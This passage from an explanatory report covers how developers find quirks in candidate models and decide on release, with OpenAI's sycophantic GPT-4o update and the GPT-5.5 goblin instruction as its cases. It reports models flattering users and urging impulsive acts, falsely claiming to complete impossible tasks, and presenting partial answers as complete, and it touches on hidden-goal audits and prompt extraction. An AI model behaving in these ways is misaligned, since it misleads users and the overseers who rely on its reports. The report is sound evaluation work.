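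Kocher and colleagues propose a simpler method. They feed 1,000 ordinary web texts to the old and new models. At each of the first 30 tokens of each text, they subtract the old model's score for every possible next token from the new model's. They record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of these 30,000 positions, then list the tokens they recorded most often.

This method can detect changes that sampling would never show. Suppose training raises the probability of "goblin" at some point in a news article from one in a billion to one in ten million. Nobody would see the word in sampled text, but its score relative to the other tokens rises by $\ln 100$, or 4.6.

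When Kocher and colleagues applied this to an open copy of the model with 52 false beliefs, the top tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one belief) and the names of several chemical elements were near the top. Spanish or multilingual texts also brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

These results are impressive for a test that takes so little effort, but the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. For example, they matched "math" to a belief that reward models rate answers highly when they reassure the user that mathematics is hard. An auditor without the list would learn only that something about mathematics had changed. In a separate test, though, giving the tokens to an AI investigator improved its guesses about what a model had been trained on.

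When a habit has a trigger, the text used to compare the models matters. If training had only raised the score of "goblin", the growth in mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would imply an increase of about 3.7 under the Nerdy personality and 0.5 under the default one. Plain web text might not reveal the smaller increase, so a developer should repeat the comparison with every system prompt in use. The method also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and researchers have mostly tested it on narrowly fine-tuned models. When Kempf and colleagues tried a related method, which looks for the tokens on which two models disagree most, it mainly found differences in formatting.

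### Amplifying the difference

A developer can also exaggerate whatever changed between two models and see what the result writes. Let $p_{\text{old}}(u \mid h)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(u \mid h)$ be the probabilities that the models give token $u$ after the text $h$. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sets out the formula, which in this notation is

$$\log p_\alpha(u \mid h) = \log p_{\text{new}}(u \mid h) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(u \mid h) - \log p_{\text{old}}(u \mid h)\big] - \log Z_\alpha(h)$$

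where $Z_\alpha(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the old model and 0 gives the new one. Positive values go further in the direction that training took.

Each increase of 1 in $\alpha$ then changes the odds between any two given tokens by the same factor. Suppose, for example, that the odds of "goblin" against "problem" were 1 to 10,000 in the old model and are 1 to 1,000 in the new one. They become 1 to 100 when $\alpha$ is 1, 1 to 10 when it is 2, and 1 to 1 when it is 3. A habit that would have taken thousands of replies to notice could then appear in a few dozen.

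The method also works in reverse. If fine-tuning has suppressed a fault, moving away from the fine-tuned model should make the fault more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* uses the formula for this purpose.

Amplification exaggerates harmless changes as well as faults. If the new model also uses tables more often than the old one, the amplified model will produce tables everywhere. Strong amplification eventually makes the text incoherent, and Kocher and colleagues point out that this may happen before a very unlikely token becomes common enough to appear. The same value of $\alpha$ also has different effects on different pairs of models, so a setting that works for one pair may ruin the text for another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* recommends measuring the distance from the unamplified model by KL divergence instead.

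A fault does not occur at the same rate in the amplified model as in the real one. Developers can use the amplified replies to find faults to look for, but they must then count those faults in ordinary replies or correct for the amplification by importance sampling.

### Auditing the causes

All the methods described so far require a finished candidate, or at least a model that has already begun to change. A developer can look for faults earlier by examining the reward signals and the training data.

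Reinforcement learning generates and scores a large number of responses, and these can be used to check every word. For each response that contains a word $w$, the developer subtracts the average score of responses to the same task that don't contain it. Averaged over the $m$ responses with the word, this gives

$$\Delta_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(r_j - \bar r_j\big)$$

where $r_j$ is the response's score and $\bar r_j$ is the average for the others. A positive value is a warning that training may make the word more common, even if it is still rare.

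Rare words are again hard to detect. If "goblin" appears in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a million responses contain 100 examples. If scores for the same task have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of $\Delta_w$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{100}$, or $0.1\sigma$. In a search of 50,000 words, where $z$ must reach 4.9, the audit would detect the word only if the reward favoured it by about half a standard deviation. The audit could miss smaller preferences, which could still accumulate during training.

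OpenAI's goblin audit was easier than a blind search because the researchers already knew which words to check. If they had searched 50,000 words blindly, they would have needed at least about 87 datasets to distinguish the audit's result, 76.2% of datasets, from chance. OpenAI doesn't say how many it had. The published evidence therefore shows that a reward audit can help explain a known habit, but not that it can find an unknown one.

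A developer can run the same search on the examples for supervised fine-tuning. This means comparing word counts in the examples with those in earlier training data or human writing, then reading the passages with words that are more common in the examples. This would have exposed the many creature words in the data for GPT-5.5 without anyone having to run the model. As with outputs, a reviewer has to separate tics from legitimate uses.

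Searching by meaning can find passages that have no particular word in common. Anthropic found that searching training data this way was one of the keys to winning the hidden-goal game, along with tools for examining the model's internals. AuditBench's investigators had no access to training data, which may be part of the reason they did better with prompting tools than with internals. Concept Influence, an approach that the research organisation FAR.AI lists in *All Publications*, traces a behaviour back to training data using a direction inside the model that represents a concept, instead of individual test examples. It is more useful for explaining a fault than for discovering one, because a developer has to know the behaviour before tracing it.

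Data audits will also miss some faults, however good the search. In the experiment with number sequences, a model learned to prefer owls from data that never mentioned them. Neither the training data nor the rewards would reveal a fault caused by a later edit to the system prompt, as with Grok, or by a faulty server.

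## How test results and warnings enter the release decision

A developer that finds an odd habit in a candidate model can retrain the model, release it with an instruction against the habit, or release it unchanged. Test results may show that the model mentions goblins in 30 of every 100,000 replies, but the developer still has to decide whether that justifies delaying a model that is better at most other things. OpenAI made two such decisions a year apart and later described both in some detail.

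### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Willison (2025) quotes the model calling a Reddit user's proposal to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more serious effects, in which the model fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

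To build such an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

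An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering reply, while users' ratings add two. If ratings have a share $w$ of the total weight, the net reward for flattery is

$$-1\,(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1$$

With $w$ at 0.1, flattery loses 0.7 points. If three changes each raise $w$ by 0.1, testing them one at a time would still show a penalty for flattery. Together they raise $w$ to 0.4, and flattery gains 0.2 points.

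OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account lists feedback as one of several changes that contributed, and calls this an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, which would show whether feedback alone was enough to cause the problem.

### Why OpenAI released it

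Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tried the best few on some users. OpenAI released the version that won, known internally as HH. The table combines the Times account with OpenAI's.

| Check before release | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
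| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | generally good | none in the release process tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | HH was among the highest-scoring versions | the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small group of users | users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | flattery can improve both results |
| Hands-on testing by staff | some testers said the model felt slightly off | staff had no agreed way to weigh this against the numbers |

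OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. A sycophancy test might have changed the decision. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The two accounts differ on how specific the staff's warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to the team, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. In that case, the company had a more specific warning than OpenAI describes, but no reliable way to get it to the people deciding on the release.

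The trial results were also weaker evidence against the warning than they seemed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of candidates are too flattering, and that testers have misgivings about 80% of those and 20% of the others. If testers have misgivings about a candidate, the probability that it is too flattering rises from 10% to 31%. If users like 90% of the too-flattering candidates and 60% of the others, a successful trial raises that probability again, to 40%. A successful trial will raise it whenever flattery makes success more likely.

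### The rollback and the promised changes

By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that the update was a mistake. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI hasn't published the wording of the prompt change. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. Willison suspects that OpenAI removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If he is right, the prompt may have made the learned tendency worse, a possibility not covered by OpenAI's explanation, which is about training.

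Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, from late March, was also too flattering, but OpenAI kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases extend well beyond the few days HH was in use, so one can't attribute them to that update.

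OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement. Previously, it had mostly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations even for minor updates.

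OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. This was reasonable, since it is hard to please 500 million weekly users with one style, but the personalities ChatGPT later offered included Nerdy, whose reward signal favoured mentions of goblins.

### GPT-5.5 and the goblin instruction

OpenAI staff knew before release that GPT-5.5 had a habit of mentioning goblins, but training had begun before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI suppressed the habit in Codex with an instruction. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning any animal or creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of base instructions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins'*.

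There is a good case for this kind of patch. A developer can add or remove an instruction in minutes, whereas retraining takes much longer and could introduce new faults. Goblin metaphors do little harm in a coding tool. GPT-5.5 was also less likely than earlier models to accidentally delete users' work, so holding it back because of the metaphors would have kept people on a model with a higher risk of doing so. The patch didn't replace a repair, since OpenAI had also changed its training for later models.

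The instruction's main weakness is that it covers only the products that include it. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins, gremlins and trolls more often on LMArena, a model-comparison site that used no such instruction. Users of OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer, also saw more of these mentions. Such an instruction can also hide the fault from the developer. If OpenAI had counted mentions of goblins only in Codex after adding the instruction, it would have underestimated the tendency left in the model's weights.

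Instructions can also have side effects or stop working. Anthropic's 100-word limit on Claude Code's answers lowered one evaluation score by 3%, and GPT-5.2 eventually returned to its usual theme despite nine prohibitions. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the goblin instruction works, but it published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Anyone could therefore run the same few thousand coding tasks with and without it, then compare how often creature words appear and how many tasks succeed.

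The public learned about the fault from the instruction meant to patch it. GPT-5.5's system card, dated 23 April 2026, doesn't mention goblins, although OpenAI had promised a year earlier to be open about known limitations. After people found the instruction, the academic Ethan Mollick inferred in a post, which Engadget reproduces, that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

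Anthropic has also used prompts to patch problems it found in testing. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that updates to the Claude app's system prompt largely dealt with some safety issues, and that it was working to correct them through training in future models.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can reduce the cost of a wrong decision by releasing a model in stages:

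1. Choose the measures to watch and the results that would end the trial. These are the stopping rules.
2. Give the new version to a small random share of users, and keep a similar group on the old one.
3. Compare the two groups.
4. If no stopping rule applies, increase the share in steps, perhaps to 10% and then 50%, and compare again each time.
5. Keep the old version ready, so that engineers can return everyone to it.

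OpenAI's user trials cover the second and third steps. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o release mentions safety tests that could block a launch, but it doesn't mention a stopping rule for the trial.

Developers need to set these rules in advance because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the new version is no different from the old one, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a difference, five checks during a trial have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring a difference of 2.6 standard errors at each check, instead of 2.0, keeps the overall risk below 5%. Without a rule, staff who want to release the model can also explain away a bad result.

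The choice of measures matters at least as much. A rule that stopped the trial if users became less satisfied would have let HH through. A better rule would also have covered an unexpected rise in daily use and required staff to check a sample of conversations for sycophancy. The length of a trial matters too, because users may enjoy praise for a few days before it becomes irritating or harmful. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

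A staged release can find faults that laboratory tests miss because it includes everything in the live product: real servers, stored memories, attached files, and people who come back the next day. It can also detect small changes quickly. Suppose a chatbot produces a billion replies a day and a trial covers 1% of them, or about 400,000 an hour. If mentions of goblins rise from 10 to 27.5 per 100,000 replies, as in the earlier invented example, a search comparing the frequencies of 50,000 different words would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise after an hour, if the control group is as large and the replies are independent. A few heavy users could distort the counts, so a real trial would need longer.

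Rarer harms are harder to detect without exposing more people. The next table assumes 500 million weekly users, a fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000 in a week, and a one in ten chance that a harmed user complains. All three numbers are illustrative, though the user count matches OpenAI's figure for April 2025.

| Share of users in the trial | People exposed | Expected number harmed in a week | Expected complaints | Chance of at least one complaint |
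|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 5 million | 50 | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 50 million | 500 | 50 | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 500 million | 5,000 | 500 | nearly 100% |

One complaint wouldn't stop a trial, since the old version also causes some complaints. A 1% trial might therefore harm dozens of people before the developer had clear evidence. This is far better than harming 5,000, but people in a randomised trial usually don't know they are testing anything. The early testing phase that OpenAI promised would rely on volunteers, which is fairer. But people who volunteer to test chatbots are probably more experienced with them than the average user, and may be less vulnerable to flattery.

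Rollback can't undo everything. A user may already have acted on bad advice, and any notes the faulty version saved to memory could influence the restored version.

### Finding faults in users' reactions

Once a model is in wide use, its users' reactions can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI looks for such faults without needing a list of them. AI judges read past conversations from users whose settings allow it, and look for those in which the user's mood gets worse. They then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases.

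Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful sign of a violation, but reviewing only these conversations could miss most of the conversations with violations. For example, if mood worsens in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as in the rest, the review would cover only 18% of the conversations with violations.

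Some of the faults would be hard to identify without the user's reaction. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained of losing all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. This method can therefore detect at least some habits that are harmless in a single reply.

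It would probably be less useful for detecting goblins that amuse people, and it could miss sycophancy for the same reason the 2025 trial did. A flattered user may stay cheerful while getting terrible advice. Sheahan says that OpenAI uses mood only to find conversations worth examining and doesn't train models to improve it. That precaution matters because rewarding models for pleasing users contributed to the GPT-4o problem.

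OpenAI also tested the judges on examples that human experts had rated for severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 matched the experts' ratings better than the older models o3 and o1, and was better at finding real faults without raising false alarms. But the test set contained a higher share of faults than ordinary traffic does, which makes a judge's flags look more reliable. If a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, 94% of its flags would be correct when half the conversations are faulty, but only 14% would be correct when 1% are faulty. Staff would then have to read about seven flagged conversations to find each real fault.

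As another check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and reproduced known differences, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is reassuring, but a known difference is easier to verify than a new one.

### Turning old faults into new tests

A conversation in which one model failed can become a test for the next, as in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims in GPT-5.5's replies were 23% more likely to be correct than those in GPT-5.4's, but the share of replies with at least one error was only 3% lower, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply. A developer who reported only the first figure would overstate the improvement for users.

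Tests built from saved failures can exaggerate progress. If a prompt produces a fault 10% of the time and the developer saves it after seeing the fault once, the old model would pass a fresh attempt 90% of the time. A candidate that also passes 90% of the time hasn't improved. The developer therefore has to run the saved prompts through both models again. Even then, these prompts reflect the old model's weaknesses, and the candidate may fail on different ones.

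False promises to work in the background and repeated requests for confirmation appear among Sheahan's examples and among the 20 categories that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4 using simulated deployments. This overlap doesn't prove that Sheahan's study led to the tests, because graders for these faults may already have existed.

Anthropic also uses past incidents this way. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and "scenarios modeled on real incidents" to its alignment tests, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

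### What developers disclose in system cards

System cards from 2026 show that developers regularly release models with known faults. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deception in its other tests of covert behaviour. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi interprets the card's results on replayed ChatGPT conversations as a large improvement in a similar fault, presenting partial answers as complete. Both results could be right, because ordinary conversations contain few impossible programming tasks, but programmers would have more reason to worry about Apollo's.

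OpenAI handled two other warning signs in the same card differently. GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the model was translating hateful text at users' request, which OpenAI's rules allow. The company also suspected that false alarms explained an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but released the model before confirming this. Thezvi objects that a developer without time to investigate a flawed alignment test should assume the worst until it has investigated.

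Anthropic's cards include similar trade-offs. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model tested when run as an agent without the usual production safeguards. In long conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but it still released the models.

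Some disclosures concern behaviour that is merely odd. In "answer thrashing", a model in training works out one answer, writes another, notices the mistake and keeps repeating it. *Answer Thrashing* (hugobowne) summarises Anthropic's account of this behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. The model usually recovered but occasionally gave up without answering, and its text sometimes expressed frustration or distress. Anthropic had already included a section on the behaviour in the model welfare chapter of its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

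### How serious should a quirk be before it delays a release?

People who see small quirks as cosmetic can point out that every model ships with some. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. If a developer checked 300 and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 15 would look bad even in a sound model. Delaying the release for each one would keep improvements from users and might teach staff to ignore warnings.

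Others see a quirk as evidence that the developer doesn't fully understand its training. After the GPT-4o update, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune it was "concerning" that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the company's. A goblin metaphor is much less serious than flattery, but both came from training that rewarded something OpenAI hadn't meant to encourage. If a reward meant for one personality can affect ordinary replies, a reward that favoured something harmful might do the same, and the result might be harder for users to notice.

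The first argument is stronger when deciding whether to delay a release, and the second when deciding whether to investigate. A harmless quirk may not justify a delay but can still justify several days of a researcher's time, particularly if the developer is about to train another model with the same rewards. If OpenAI had investigated the goblin mentions in November 2025, it might have prevented the habit in GPT-5.5. The cause would have been harder to find then, though, because the mentions were probably much less concentrated among Nerdy users in earlier models.
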